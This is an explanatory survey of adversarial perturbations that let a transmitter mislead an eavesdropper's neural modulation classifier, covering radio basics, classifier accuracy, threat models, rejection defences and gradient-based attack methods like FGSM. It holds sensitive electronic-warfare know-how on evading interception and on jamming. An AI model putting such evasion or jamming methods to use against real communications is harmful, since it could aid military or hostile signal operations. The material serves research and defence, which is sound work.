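# Perturbing Military Radio Signals to Mislead an Eavesdropper's Modulation Classifier

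## Radio modulation, interception and automatic classification

Adversarial perturbation of a radio signal disguises how a transmission is modulated. The transmitter adds a small, calculated distortion to its signal. An eavesdropper's software then misidentifies the modulation scheme (the rule by which bits become changes in a radio wave), while the intended receiver still decodes the message. The idea comes from image recognition, where changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel it. Hameed, György and Gündüz (2019), in *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*, and Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, were among the first to apply it to a transmitter protecting its own link. Most of the evidence since then comes from simulations rather than radios in the field.

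The eavesdropper's software is an automatic modulation classifier, which takes the numbers that a radio receiver records and labels the modulation scheme without being told which one to expect. The effect a perturbation can have depends on what those numbers are and how well a classifier can identify the scheme from them when nobody is trying to deceive it.

### From bits to I/Q samples

A transmitter carries bits on a sine wave of fixed frequency, called the carrier, by changing the wave's amplitude, phase (how far through its cycle it is) or frequency. Engineers write the transmitted wave as I·cos(2πft) − Q·sin(2πft), where f is the carrier frequency. The in-phase component I and the quadrature component Q together determine the wave's amplitude and phase. When I and Q are plotted as a point on a plane, the point's distance from the origin is the amplitude and its angle from the I axis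 is the phase.

A receiver recovers I and Q by multiplying the incoming wave by a cosine and sine that it generates at the carrier frequency, filtering out the resulting high frequencies, and measuring what remains at regular intervals. Each pair of measurements is one I/Q sample. In *HFEMCNet*, Ijaz and Aafaq (2026) describe N samples as a table of two rows and N columns, which is the input to a classifier that works on raw samples.

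Most digital schemes use only certain points on the I/Q plane, which together form the scheme's constellation. Each point represents a fixed group of bits, and each transmission of a point is called a symbol. BPSK (binary phase-shift keying) has two points on opposite sides of the centre, so a symbol carries one bit. QPSK has four points on a circle, and 8PSK has eight. In 16-QAM (quadrature amplitude modulation), the points form a square grid, so amplitude varies as well as phase.

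| Scheme | Points | Bits per symbol | Arrangement | Smallest gap between points, at average power 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 2 | 1 | opposite each other | 2.00 |
| QPSK | 4 | 2 | circle, 90° apart | 1.41 |
| 8PSK | 8 | 3 | circle, 45° apart | 0.77 |
| 16-QAM | 16 | 4 | 4 × 4 grid | 0.63 |
| 64-QAM | 64 | 6 | 8 × 8 grid | 0.31 |

The last column shows the drawback of sending data faster. A scheme with more points sends more bits in the same time, but at the same power its points are closer together, so a smaller disturbance can push a received sample closer to a wrong point than to the right one.

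In frequency-shift keying, the transmitter signals a bit by moving briefly to a slightly higher or lower frequency. On the I/Q plane, this appears as a point moving around a circle, one way for the higher frequency and the other way for the lower. The information is in the direction and speed of the rotation rather than in fixed positions. CPFSK and GFSK, which appear in most classification experiments, are smoothed versions of this scheme.

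Most samples of a real signal lie between the points on its constellation diagram. Sudden jumps from point to point would spill energy into neighbouring frequencies, so the transmitter uses a pulse-shaping filter to smooth the transitions, which spreads each symbol over several samples. O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016) remark in *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks* that after this filtering even an expert cannot immediately tell all the common schemes apart by looking at the waveform.

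### Noise and errors

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the signal's power divided by the noise power. Radio engineers express it in decibels (dB), as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. At 0 dB the signal and the noise have equal power. At 10 dB the signal has ten times the noise's power, at 20 dB a hundred times, and at −20 dB a hundredth. Adding 3 dB roughly doubles the ratio.

The intended receiver needs a low bit error rate (BER), which is the number of wrongly decoded bits divided by the number sent. The BER depends heavily on the modulation scheme. At an SNR of 10 dB per symbol, with random noise as the only impairment, textbook theory gives about four errors per million bits for BPSK and about six per hundred for 16-QAM.

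Forward error correction lowers such error rates. Before modulating, the transmitter adds redundant bits that the receiver can use to repair errors. The simplest method sends every bit three times and lets the receiver take a majority vote, though practical codes correct errors much better with the same overhead. The code rate is the share of transmitted bits that carry data, which is one third in this example. Because the receiver can repair some errors, the transmitter can deliberately distort its signal. Hameed and colleagues aim for perturbations large enough to mislead the eavesdropper but small enough for the intended receiver's error correction to handle.

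### The steps of an interception

Hameed and colleagues divide an interception into four steps. The eavesdropper tunes to the transmission's frequency, detects whether a signal is present, extracts features such as the modulation scheme, and uses them to demodulate the signal into a stream of bits.

An eavesdropper does all this with less information than the intended receiver, which has agreed with the transmitter on a frequency, a modulation scheme and a way of synchronising. The eavesdropper has to find the signal and isolate it in time and frequency by itself, and it makes errors. Flowers and colleagues simulate one kind of error by letting the eavesdropper mistune by up to 1% of its sampling rate. Over 128 samples, a 1% error rotates the constellation through more than a full circle, which smears the four clusters of QPSK into a ring.

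An eavesdropper cannot recover the bits without knowing the modulation scheme, because the same sample represents different bits under different schemes. For example, a clean sample at an angle of 45° and an amplitude of 1 is one of four possible points in QPSK and yields two bits, but in 8PSK it is one of eight and yields three. 16-QAM at the same average power has no point at that position, so a demodulator would round to a neighbouring point and produce four incorrect bits. After a few symbols the number of bits is also wrong, which leaves later error correction or decryption with nothing usable to work on. If the signal is frequency-shift keyed, the demodulator should be measuring frequency instead of position.

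Hameed and colleagues conclude that an eavesdropper who cannot identify the modulation scheme is unlikely to recover the message. This argument is strongest when the eavesdropper must act immediately, because one with a recording and a short list of candidate schemes could try the demodulator for each and look for output with recognisable structure, such as a known error-correcting code.

Encryption does not stop the earlier steps of interception. It scrambles the bits before they reach the modulator, so the wave keeps the same frequency, strength and constellation. An eavesdropper who cannot read the message can still learn that someone is transmitting, where in the spectrum, and with what modulation. Knowing the modulation is useful in itself, for example for jamming. Other protections act at earlier steps than encryption does. Covert communication tries to prevent detection, and physical-layer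 security limits how much information the eavesdropper can extract by demodulating the signal. Perturbing the signal to mislead a classifier targets the third step, identifying the modulation. It can be used alongside encryption, or help where a small device has too little computing power for strong encryption.

### Likelihoods, features and networks

In principle, the best way to identify the modulation is to calculate, for each candidate scheme, how probable the recorded samples would be if the transmitter had used it, and then choose the scheme that gives the highest probability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition*, write this as choosing the scheme Q that maximises p(r | Q), where r is the received signal and all schemes are equally likely beforehand. For BPSK, the calculation measures how well two points plus noise explain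 the samples, and for QPSK it uses four points plus noise.

A likelihood test is difficult to apply because the probability of r also depends on how the signal faded and reflected on its way, on the noise power, and on errors in timing, frequency and phase. The receiver has to know these quantities, estimate them or average over all their possible values. This takes a lot of computation and requires knowledge that an eavesdropper lacks.

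Classifiers built on hand-made features give up optimal accuracy to reduce computation. An engineer picks a few statistics that differ between modulation schemes, and a simple rule such as a decision tree compares them with thresholds. The most popular statistics are high-order cumulants, which are combinations of averages of powers of the signal. They are attractive because Gaussian noise, the usual model of receiver noise, has cumulants of zero above the second order, so in theory the noise does not affect them.

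One fourth-order cumulant used to classify modulation is, for symbols x, the average of |x|⁴, minus the squared magnitude of the average of x², minus twice the square of the average of |x|². At average power 1 it equals −2 for BPSK, −1 for QPSK and 8PSK, −0.68 for 16-QAM and −0.62 for 64-QAM. A threshold at −1.5 picks out BPSK, and a related cumulant separates QPSK from 8PSK. The gap between 16-QAM and 64-QAM is only 0.06, while an estimate from 16 symbols of 16-QAM scatters by about 0.3 even without noise, because the transmitter happens to send some points more often than others. Cumulants work well with long recordings and few candidate schemes. Huang and colleagues list a decision tree on fourth-order cumulants, published by Swami and a co-author in 2000, that chose correctly among four schemes at least 98% of the time at 5 dB.

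A neural network does not need an engineer to choose the statistics. It is a long formula with many thousands of adjustable numbers, or weights, that turns the table of I/Q samples directly into a score for each scheme. Training uses labelled examples to adjust the weights so as to reduce a loss, which measures how little probability the network gave to the correct label. O'Shea and colleagues compared such a network with several classifiers that used hand-made moment features. The network generally matched their accuracy at an SNR 5 to 10 dB lower. Part of that margin may come from the short recordings in the test, because statistics that need averaging work rather poorly on them, but an eavesdropper often has only a short recording too.

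### The usual network and the usual dataset

The network from that 2016 work, which later papers call VT-CNN2, became the standard target for research on deception. It has only four layers, and its first training run took about nine minutes on one graphics card. The first two layers are convolutional, which means they slide short filters along the samples and record where each filter's pattern occurs. The designers thought these filters would come to resemble the matched filters of an ordinary receiver, which peak when the expected symbol shape passes by. In the version that Flowers and colleagues use, the first layer applies 256 filters, each seven samples long, to I and Q separately, and the second applies 80 filters that combine the two. A layer of 256 units then combines the results, and a final layer gives each modulation scheme a score, known as a logit. The scheme with the highest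 score is the network's classification.

The most commonly used dataset is RML2016.10a, a synthetic collection that O'Shea and West (2016) describe in *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio*. It covers 11 modulation schemes. Eight are digital: BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK, 16-QAM, 64-QAM, CPFSK, GFSK and PAM4, whose four points lie on a line. Three are analog: wideband FM, double-sideband AM (AM-DSB) and single-sideband AM (AM-SSB). Each scheme has 1,000 examples at each of 20 signal-to-noise ratios, from −20 to 18 dB in steps of 2 dB, for a total of 220,000 examples of 128 I/Q samples each. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) chose the dataset and its network for *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, an early study of how to fool such a classifier, because both were public. Many later experimenters have used the same dataset and network.

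O'Shea and West made the digital examples by randomising the bits of Shakespeare's works, so that all symbols were equally common, and then modulating them. For the analog examples, they modulated an episode of the podcast *Serial*. They then used simulation software to add clock and oscillator drift, fading, reflections and noise. Finally, they scaled every example to the same energy so that classifiers could not use signal strength.

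Each example has 128 samples. O'Shea and colleagues report 8 samples per symbol for their 2016 data, as do Flowers and colleagues for RML2016.10a. At that rate, an example covers only 16 symbols, so a 64-QAM signal can use at most a quarter of the points in its constellation. *Distributed Deep Learning Models for Wireless Signal Classification with Low-Cost Spectrum Sensors* (Rajendran, Meert and colleagues, 2017) instead gives 4 samples per symbol, which would make 32 symbols. When Flowers and colleagues trained the same network on examples of 128, 256 and 512 samples from a dataset of their own, accuracy rose with length at every SNR from 0 to 20 dB.

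### How accurate classifiers are now

In September 2026, Ijaz and Aafaq reported the accuracy of 14 networks on RML2016.10a at every noise level. Random guessing among the 11 schemes would be right 9% of the time. The table gives results for three of the networks: the convolutional one from 2016; MCLDNN, a 2020 design that adds recurrent layers, which read the samples in order and retain information from earlier ones; and the new HFEMCNet, which also takes the signal's frequency spectrum as input.

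| SNR | 2016 network | MCLDNN (2020) | HFEMCNet (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 dB | 9.0% | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| −10 dB | 25.3% | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| −4 dB | 64.8% | 65.9% | 70.1% |
| 0 dB | 78.1% | 88.4% | 90.2% |
| 10 dB | 82.2% | 91.6% | 93.0% |
| 18 dB | 81.6% | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| Average of all 20 levels | 56.0% | 61.8% | 62.6% |

HFEMCNet is most accurate at 12 dB, where it scores 94.1%. Other recent results are close. In July 2026 Huang and colleagues trained eight well-known networks ten times each from different random starts, and the best accuracy on this dataset was 91.6%, from a purely recurrent network at 12 dB. They also list IQFormer, a 2025 network that combines I/Q samples with a time-frequency picture of the signal, at 92.7% or better at 10 dB on the same 11 schemes. A one-point difference between networks means little. The usual test share is a fifth of the dataset, or 2,200 examples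 per noise level, and with that many examples chance alone moves a score by about half a point.

Ten years of new designs have thus raised accuracy by roughly ten percentage points where the signal is at least as strong as the noise. They have not improved it at −10 dB, and at −20 dB no network does better than chance. This affects how to interpret experiments on deception, because a perturbation can only remove accuracy the classifier already had, and an average over all 20 signal-to-noise levels includes many at which the eavesdropper was already failing.

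Reported accuracies for the same network can also differ. Huang and colleagues list the 2016 design's accuracy at 0 dB as 90% or more, while the table above gives 78%. This is probably because the network's designers first tested it on a predecessor of RML2016.10a. An early release, RML2016.04c, is certainly easier, and MCLDNN reached 99.1% on it in Huang and colleagues' own runs.

Even with a strong signal, accuracy on RML2016.10a levels off well short of 100%, and much of the error comes from confusion between a few pairs of schemes. All eight of Huang and colleagues' networks confused 16-QAM and 64-QAM at 0 dB. Both schemes use square grids whose points partly overlap, so a few 64-QAM symbols can look like 16-QAM. Classifiers often label wideband FM as AM-DSB because both schemes send a bare carrier when the speaker in the source podcast pauses, and no classifier could tell the two apart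 during those pauses.

O'Shea and colleagues explain the confusion of 8PSK with QPSK in a similar way. Alternate points of the 8PSK constellation form a QPSK constellation, so a run of symbols that uses only those points is indistinguishable from QPSK. Such runs are too rare to explain many of the errors. With random bits, 16 symbols in a row stay within one such set of points about once in 33,000 examples, and 8 symbols about once in 128. Most of the errors probably come from 8PSK examples that resemble QPSK after fading and drift have blurred them.

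Longer examples and more training data raise the highest accuracy that classifiers can reach. RML2018.01a, a later dataset that originated with O'Shea, Roy and Clancy's *Over the Air Deep Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2017), has 24 schemes and about 2.5 million examples of 1,024 samples each, and includes some signals recorded over the air. On this dataset, HFEMCNet reaches a peak accuracy of 98.9%, while the 2016 network reaches only 68.7%. This is a reason for caution about deception experiments that target only the 2016 network, because it is no longer a good stand-in for a capable eavesdropper.

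How well these scores would carry over to live signals is much less certain. Huang and colleagues observe that most published results still come from simulated data. In *Large Scale Radio Frequency Signal Classification*, Boegner, Gulati and colleagues (2022) argue that existing training sets have too little variety, in signal types and in distortions, to show how a classifier would perform in the real world. They found that a larger network did about as well as a small one on RML2018.01a, which they attribute to the limited complexity of the signals. DeepSig, the company whose team made the RadioML datasets, now offers them for "historical and educational usage" and advises researchers to build new ones from real data.

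## The aims, knowledge and position of each party

The transmitter aims to deliver its message and to mislead the eavesdropper's classifier. Flowers and colleagues put delivery first, because evading the eavesdropper is of little use if the message arrives corrupted.

In Hameed and colleagues' formulation, the transmitter turns its bits into a sequence of samples x using modulation scheme s, adds a perturbation δ, and scales the sum to keep its average power within the original limit. The intended receiver gets this signal plus noise and decodes it as though δ were not there. Its measure of success is the BER. The eavesdropper gets the same transmission with different noise and outputs a label ŝ. Its measure of success is the probability that ŝ = s, which the transmitter wants to lower while keeping the BER acceptable. Power used for δ is unavailable for the message, and δ acts as additional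 noise for an intended receiver that does not know about it.

Two ratios describe the strength of a perturbation. The signal-to-perturbation ratio (SPR) is the signal's power divided by the perturbation's, so a lower SPR means a stronger perturbation. The perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) is the perturbation's power divided by the noise power. In decibels, PNR equals SNR minus SPR. The signal and perturbation leave the same antenna and weaken together, so the SPR is the same at both receivers, but the PNR can differ greatly. Suppose the SPR is 15 dB, and the SNR is 10 dB at the eavesdropper and 20 dB at the intended receiver, which is closer. The perturbation is then 5 dB below the noise at the eavesdropper but 5 dB above it at the intended receiver, where it becomes the main disturbance to the signal.

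### What the eavesdropper does with the label

The most obvious use of the label is demodulation, but a jammer wants it too, because other signals can do more damage than random noise. Amuru and Buehrer give a simple example in *Optimal Jamming against Digital Modulation*. The victim sends BPSK, the jammer sends random BPSK symbols at the same power, and there is no other noise. Half the time the two symbols match and reinforce each other, and the other half they cancel and the receiver has to guess, so it gets a quarter of its bits wrong. Gaussian noise of the same power would cause errors in 15.87% of them.

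Amuru and Buehrer prove that a QPSK waveform does the most damage to QAM signals once the jamming is strong enough to push a symbol more than halfway to its neighbour, so copying the victim's waveform is not always best. For a victim with an SNR of 20 dB, their formula gives a threshold of about 13 dB above the noise for 16-QAM and 7 dB for 64-QAM. A weaker jammer generally does better to concentrate its power in short, strong bursts. The modulation label therefore helps a jammer decide how to use limited power, but a jammer with ample power would lose little by confusing 16-QAM with 64-QAM.

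These calculations are for a jammer that already knows the modulation. Thornton and Buehrer (2022), in *Linear Jamming Bandits*, argue that a real jammer rarely does. Their jammer tries different waveforms, power levels and pulse rates, and learns from the errors each choice causes. In simulations, it settled on a good strategy about ten times faster than an earlier learning method. Hiding the modulation from such a jammer would only delay it, but the delay may still be useful because timing often matters in electronic warfare. The jammer also needs some way to find out whether the victim's packets are failing.

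The modulation label is less useful for tracking a unit, because many radios share the same modulation scheme. An eavesdropper that wants to follow one particular radio can use fingerprinting, which recognises the small peculiarities that a radio's hardware leaves in its signal. *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) tests a transmitter that perturbs its signal to defeat fingerprinting. The transmitter succeeded when it knew how the eavesdropper analysed the signal, but failed when it did not know that the eavesdropper combined information from time and frequency. A perturbation designed against a modulation classifier therefore offers no assurance against fingerprinting. The label can still help a station that intercepts many signals decide which ones deserve an analyst's time.

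### Which errors count

Flowers and colleagues distinguish three results a transmitter might aim for, from easiest to hardest: lowering the classifier's confidence, causing any wrong label, and causing a particular wrong label. Researchers usually call the last two untargeted and targeted misclassification.

Flowers and colleagues measure confidence as the logit of the true scheme minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. The classifier's label is correct when this difference is positive. Reducing the difference without making it negative has no effect on an eavesdropper that takes the top label, but it can matter if the eavesdropper requires a clear margin or averages its results over several stretches of signal.

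How hard it is to cause a particular wrong label depends on both the true modulation scheme and the false one. When Flowers and colleagues perturbed one BPSK example, the classifier began to mislabel it at an SPR of about 15 dB, but the wrong label was still a scheme with fixed points on the I/Q plane, not frequency-shift keying or analog modulation. A 16-QAM example needed much less perturbation. Errors began at about 30 dB, and under the strongest perturbation the classifier labelled it 64-QAM. In *How to Make 5G Communications "Invisible"*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) tried to make an eavesdropper's detector label a transmission as noise, which they say is typically harder than making it confuse one type of signal with another.

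Some wrong labels protect the message much better than others. An eavesdropper that demodulates BPSK as QPSK, and aligns the phase as a QPSK receiver would, sees only two of the four possible bit pairs, such as 00 and 11, and can read the original bits from them. Mistaking 16-QAM for 64-QAM protects the message better. At equal average power, the 16-QAM levels fall almost midway between 64-QAM levels, so noise determines some of the bits. Counting every wrong label as a success can therefore overstate how well the message is protected, especially for BPSK.

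Scores from different experiments are also hard to compare. Flowers and colleagues report accuracy over all signals, but *Dual-Domain Constraints* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2025) reports a fooling rate, which covers only the signals that the classifier labelled correctly before the perturbation. If accuracy falls from 80% to 8% and the perturbation corrects none of the classifier's earlier mistakes, the fooling rate is 90%.

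### When the classifier refuses to answer

In *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024) let the eavesdropper's classifier reject a signal instead of labelling it when no label's score reaches a threshold. The eavesdropper then has no label to demodulate with, but it knows that someone may be deceiving it and doesn't waste computing time trying to decode the signal.

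Both sides may dislike this outcome. The transmitter has hidden its modulation but drawn attention to a signal that might have passed as routine. An analyst could now replay the recording and try other methods. The eavesdropper has detected the deception but still cannot read the message, and if it wanted to jam the signal, it would not know which waveform to use.

Rejection also makes accuracy harder to interpret, because Zhang and colleagues count a rejection as correct if the signal is perturbed and as an error if it is not. They set the threshold so that the classifier rejects 10% of the unperturbed signals it would otherwise label correctly. A classifier that labels 20% of perturbed signals correctly, rejects 50% and mislabels 30% would score 70% on those signals, although it identified the modulation of only 20%. That result is good for an eavesdropper that wants to detect deception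 but poor for one that wants the message.

To avoid rejection, a transmitter has to make the classifier give a wrong label with a score above the threshold, which takes a stronger perturbation. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* that the extra power makes it harder for the transmitter to stay unnoticed. A defence can therefore be worthwhile even if a strong enough perturbation would still defeat it.

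### Where the perturbation enters

Flowers and colleagues also sort perturbations by where they enter the system, and this affects how far an experiment resembles real use.

With *direct access*, the transmitter adds the perturbation directly to the samples at the input of the eavesdropper's classifier. Nothing can distort the perturbation on the way, and it never reaches the intended receiver. The transmitter could do this only by breaking into the eavesdropper's signal processing, so these experiments measure how badly a classifier can fail in the worst case.

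In *self protect*, the arrangement Hameed and colleagues describe, the transmitter adds the perturbation before sending the signal. The perturbation then passes through the radio channel and the eavesdropper's receiver, and it also disturbs the intended receiver.

In *cover*, a separate emitter sends the perturbation, which combines with the signal only at the eavesdropper. One larger unit could protect several small radios that lack the power or computing capacity to protect themselves, but its perturbation may not align with their signals. *Secure Communication via Modulation Order Confusion* (2026) uses the newer names "add-on" for perturbations from the transmitter and "independent" for those from an outside emitter.

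If the transmitter knows where its own receiver is, it can also aim a directional antenna there and leave the eavesdropper with a weaker signal. Flowers and colleagues do not assume that the transmitter knows either receiver's location, so they report results over a range of signal-to-noise ratios.

### Opposing units and allied listeners

Zhang and colleagues set both of their studies on a battlefield where two units of an opposing force exchange messages by radio while allied forces monitor the channels. When the allied forces detect activity in a frequency band, they classify its modulation as a step towards recovering the signal. The opposing transmitter expects this and perturbs its own signals. In both studies, "the adversary" is the transmitter, and the research aims to help the eavesdropping allied forces.

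In *Countermeasures*, Zhang and colleagues test their defence against the worst case by making three assumptions in the transmitter's favour. They assume that the transmitter knows the exact input to the classifier, that its perturbation lines up with that input sample by sample, and that it knows the classifier's architecture, perhaps from separate intelligence. They argue that the first two assumptions hold automatically because the transmitter is the source of the signal.

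The signal changes between the transmitter's antenna and the classifier's input. It fades, picks up noise and passes through the eavesdropper's filters, and the eavesdropper may tune slightly off frequency. Hameed and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work. Because the transmitter cannot know the noise in the eavesdropper's receiver, they call any perturbation calculated from the received samples an "oracle" scheme and use it only as a baseline.

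The assumption of alignment also fails because the classifier works on slices of fixed length, and the transmitter does not know where the eavesdropper will start slicing. Each sample of the perturbation stays with its signal sample, but a slice can span two perturbations. If the transmitter calculates a perturbation for samples 1 to 128 and the eavesdropper classifies samples 41 to 168, the slice contains the last 88 samples of one perturbation and the first 40 of the next. Flowers and colleagues consider some mismatch of this kind nearly certain, because the eavesdropper has to estimate when a transmission begins.

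The experiments in *Countermeasures* do not test either problem. Zhang and colleagues added the perturbations to 1,000 examples from the RadioML data at an SNR of 10 dB, which already included simulated noise and fading. The paper describes a transmitter protecting its own signal, but the experiment gives that transmitter direct access to the classifier's input. This is a reasonable way to test a defence, since perturbations that have to travel by radio will usually be less effective, but it is a poor guide to what the opposing units could achieve. The experiments also measure the classifier's accuracy without checking whether the opposing receiver could still decode the message.

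The hardest condition for the transmitter to meet is knowing the classifier. It needs the trained weights as well as the architecture to calculate the perturbation as Zhang and colleagues do. A captured receiver might contain both, but the eavesdropper could then retrain its network from a new random start, which is quick for a network as small as the 2016 one. Retraining might not protect the eavesdropper, because a perturbation made for one network often misleads another.

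The transmitter may not know whether the eavesdropper uses a neural network. According to *Secure Communication via Modulation Order Confusion*, perturbations of this kind have only limited effect on classifiers that use hand-crafted features, although Hameed and colleagues reported success against decision trees in simulation.

Wen and colleagues assume that the eavesdropper filters the signal before classifying it, and they note that the transmitter can infer the filter's width from its own signal. In their simulation, the transmitter sends 100,000 symbols a second, and pulse shaping spreads them over 135 kHz. To capture the whole signal, the eavesdropper needs a filter at least that wide. Wen and colleagues still assume that the transmitter knows the classifier, and leave unknown classifiers to future work.

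### Levels of knowledge

In a white-box experiment, the transmitter has full knowledge of the trained classifier. The term "black-box" covers several quite different situations in which it has less, so it helps to rank them from most knowledge to least.

| What the transmitter knows | Usual name | How it might find out |
|---|---|---|
| The trained classifier and any rejection mechanism | White-box | Captured or leaked software |
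| The trained classifier, but not the rejection mechanism | Grey-box | Software from before the mechanism was in use |
| The architecture and training data, but not the weights | Black-box | Leaked documents, or a public design and dataset |
| The training data only | Black-box | A public dataset |
| The classifier's answers to a few test signals | Black-box | Some visible reaction by the eavesdropper |
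| Nothing specific | Black-box | Guesses from published research |

A transmitter without access to the eavesdropper's trained classifier can train its own, called a surrogate, and calculate a perturbation that misleads it. The eavesdropper's classifier may then make the same mistake. Test signals are much less useful here than in other fields, where attackers commonly submit inputs to an online service and see the answers. An eavesdropper that only listens sends nothing back, but one that jams might reveal its classifier's output, for instance by changing its waveform when the transmitter changes modulation.

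The grey-box row matters when comparing defences, because a defence that looks strong when the transmitter does not know about it may be much weaker once the transmitter does. In their study of a hybrid defence, Zhang and colleagues compare it with an earlier system that combined a hardened network with a separate detector for suspicious signals. The earlier system's designers had tested it with perturbations calculated against the network alone. Zhang and colleagues recalculated the perturbations to get past the detector as well, so that the comparison would be on equal terms.

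The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses a similar framework for machine learning in general, sorting attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Perturbing a signal to mislead a modulation classifier is an evasion attack, which leaves the trained classifier unchanged. Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats*, instead create a backdoor by tampering with the training data.

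### Attack, defence and the reverse case

Researchers call the perturbation an attack or a defence depending on whose side they take. Hameed and colleagues call it defensive, and Wen and colleagues describe it as protecting users' privacy. Zhang and colleagues call it an attack and use "defence" for the eavesdropper's response. Flowers and colleagues take neither side, though they call the transmitter the adversary for convenience.

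Many other studies use the same terms for a different situation, in which a third party tries to mislead a friendly receiver. Such a receiver might classify modulation because its transmitter switches schemes as conditions change, and announcing every switch would use bandwidth. Sadeghi and Larsson study this situation in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, as do Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*.

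Results on how much power a third party's perturbation needs do not apply directly to a transmitter protecting its own message. The third party has no message of its own to protect, so it can use any perturbation its power allows. Hameed and colleagues consider the third party's problem much easier for that reason. For the transmitter, a perturbation strong enough to mislead the classifier might also make its message unreadable.

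Results about the radio channel from the reverse case also may not apply here, because in that case the signal and perturbation come from different places and travel by different paths. The receiver gets H₁x + H₂δ plus noise, where H₁ and H₂ describe how each path changes the wave. If the second path turns the phase by 90° more than the first, the perturbation arrives pointing in the wrong direction relative to the signal. Kim and colleagues found that perturbations failed when the third party ignored the channel, and that a perturbation designed for one receiver did not work on another. A transmitter that perturbs its own signal has only one path to the eavesdropper, which receives H(x + δ) plus noise. The perturbation keeps its direction relative to the signal, so this failure does not arise. The channel can still weaken the effect, because the classifier receives a different signal from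 the one the transmitter used in its calculation.

Findings about the classifiers themselves carry over best. Both groups used the 2016 network and the RML2016.10a dataset, and a small input change that alters the network's label has the same effect whoever makes it. Evidence that one perturbation can mislead several networks also carries over, as do methods of hardening them. Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on many different signals, is also useful to a self-protecting transmitter. They found that it worked even when shifted in time. A third party needs this property because it cannot synchronise with someone else's signal, and the transmitter needs it because it does not know where the eavesdropper's slices begin.

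## How the perturbation is calculated

A transmitter that has a copy of the eavesdropper's classifier can calculate a perturbation with the same software that engineers use to train networks. In training, the signals stay fixed and the software adjusts the weights until the loss is small. To mislead the classifier, the transmitter keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the signal until the loss is large. A transmitter without a copy can run the same calculation on a surrogate.

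### Why a small change is enough

The 2016 network takes in 128 I/Q samples, or 256 numbers, so each signal is a point in 256-dimensional space. The network in effect divides this space into regions, one for each modulation scheme. In *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025) attribute the success of such attacks to the fragile boundaries between these regions. A small change in a well-chosen direction moves a signal across a boundary.

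The direction of the perturbation matters because random changes mostly cancel. Suppose that changing any one of the 256 numbers by a small amount ε raises or lowers the loss by gε. If the transmitter chooses every sign to raise the loss, the loss rises by 256gε. With random signs, the total change is typically about 16gε, because 16 is the square root of 256. Random noise would therefore need 16 times the amplitude, or 24 dB more power, to have the same effect. With 1,024 samples, the advantage would be 33 dB. These figures are rough because the slopes of the loss change as the signal changes.

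The intended receiver is less sensitive to the same change. At 8 samples per symbol, its filter combines the samples around each symbol into one I value and one Q value. A perturbation that jumps up and down between samples largely averages out in that filter but remains in the samples the classifier receives.

A perturbation may mislead the classifier without making the signal look like another modulation scheme. Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021), in *On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition*, tested this with signals whose only impairment was Gaussian noise. The best way to make such a signal imitate BPSK is to move each symbol towards the nearer of BPSK's two points. Maroto and colleagues calculated perturbations that raised the network's score for BPSK and plotted the result. The symbols of a QPSK signal moved very slightly towards the BPSK points overall, but most of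 them moved in some other direction. The researchers conclude that the network relies on accidental regularities in its training data instead of the constellation. They tried only one signal per scheme, so the evidence is weak, but it would explain how a perturbation can mislead the classifier without moving symbols onto another scheme's points, which would make the intended receiver misread them too.

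Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a related explanation in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*. They assume that real signals lie on a thin surface within the high-dimensional space and that perturbed signals lie just off it. The network has had no training there, so its answers can be arbitrary. They carry this assumption over to radio signals from work on images.

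### The optimisation problem

The transmitter wants the classifier's label to be wrong. As Hameed and colleagues point out, a label is either right or wrong, with nothing in between, so the label alone gives no indication of which small change would help. They therefore work with the classifier's training loss, which varies smoothly:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, s) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ r

Here x is the table of I/Q samples, δ is the perturbation, s is the true modulation scheme and θ stands for the network's weights. L is the loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to s. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in δ, so r² caps the perturbation's total energy.

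Some researchers instead cap the largest absolute value in δ, written as ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, Sadeghi and Larsson consider the energy cap the natural choice for radio because it corresponds to transmitted power. To obtain a particular wrong label, the transmitter minimises the loss for that label instead of maximising the loss for the true one.

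No formula gives the exact solution, because a neural network's loss is too complicated a function of its input. The methods in use approximate the solution and differ mainly in how much computation they need.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The gradient ∇ₓL is a list of slopes, one for each input number, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. One backward pass through the network, of the kind that training also uses, yields the whole list. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) keeps only the signs:

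x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, s))

Here x* is the perturbed signal, and sign(·) is +1 for a positive slope and −1 for a negative one. If the first three slopes are +3, −1 and +2, the transmitter adds ε to the first value, subtracts ε from the second and adds ε to the third. Together these changes raise the loss by about 6ε. Every I and Q value changes by exactly ε.

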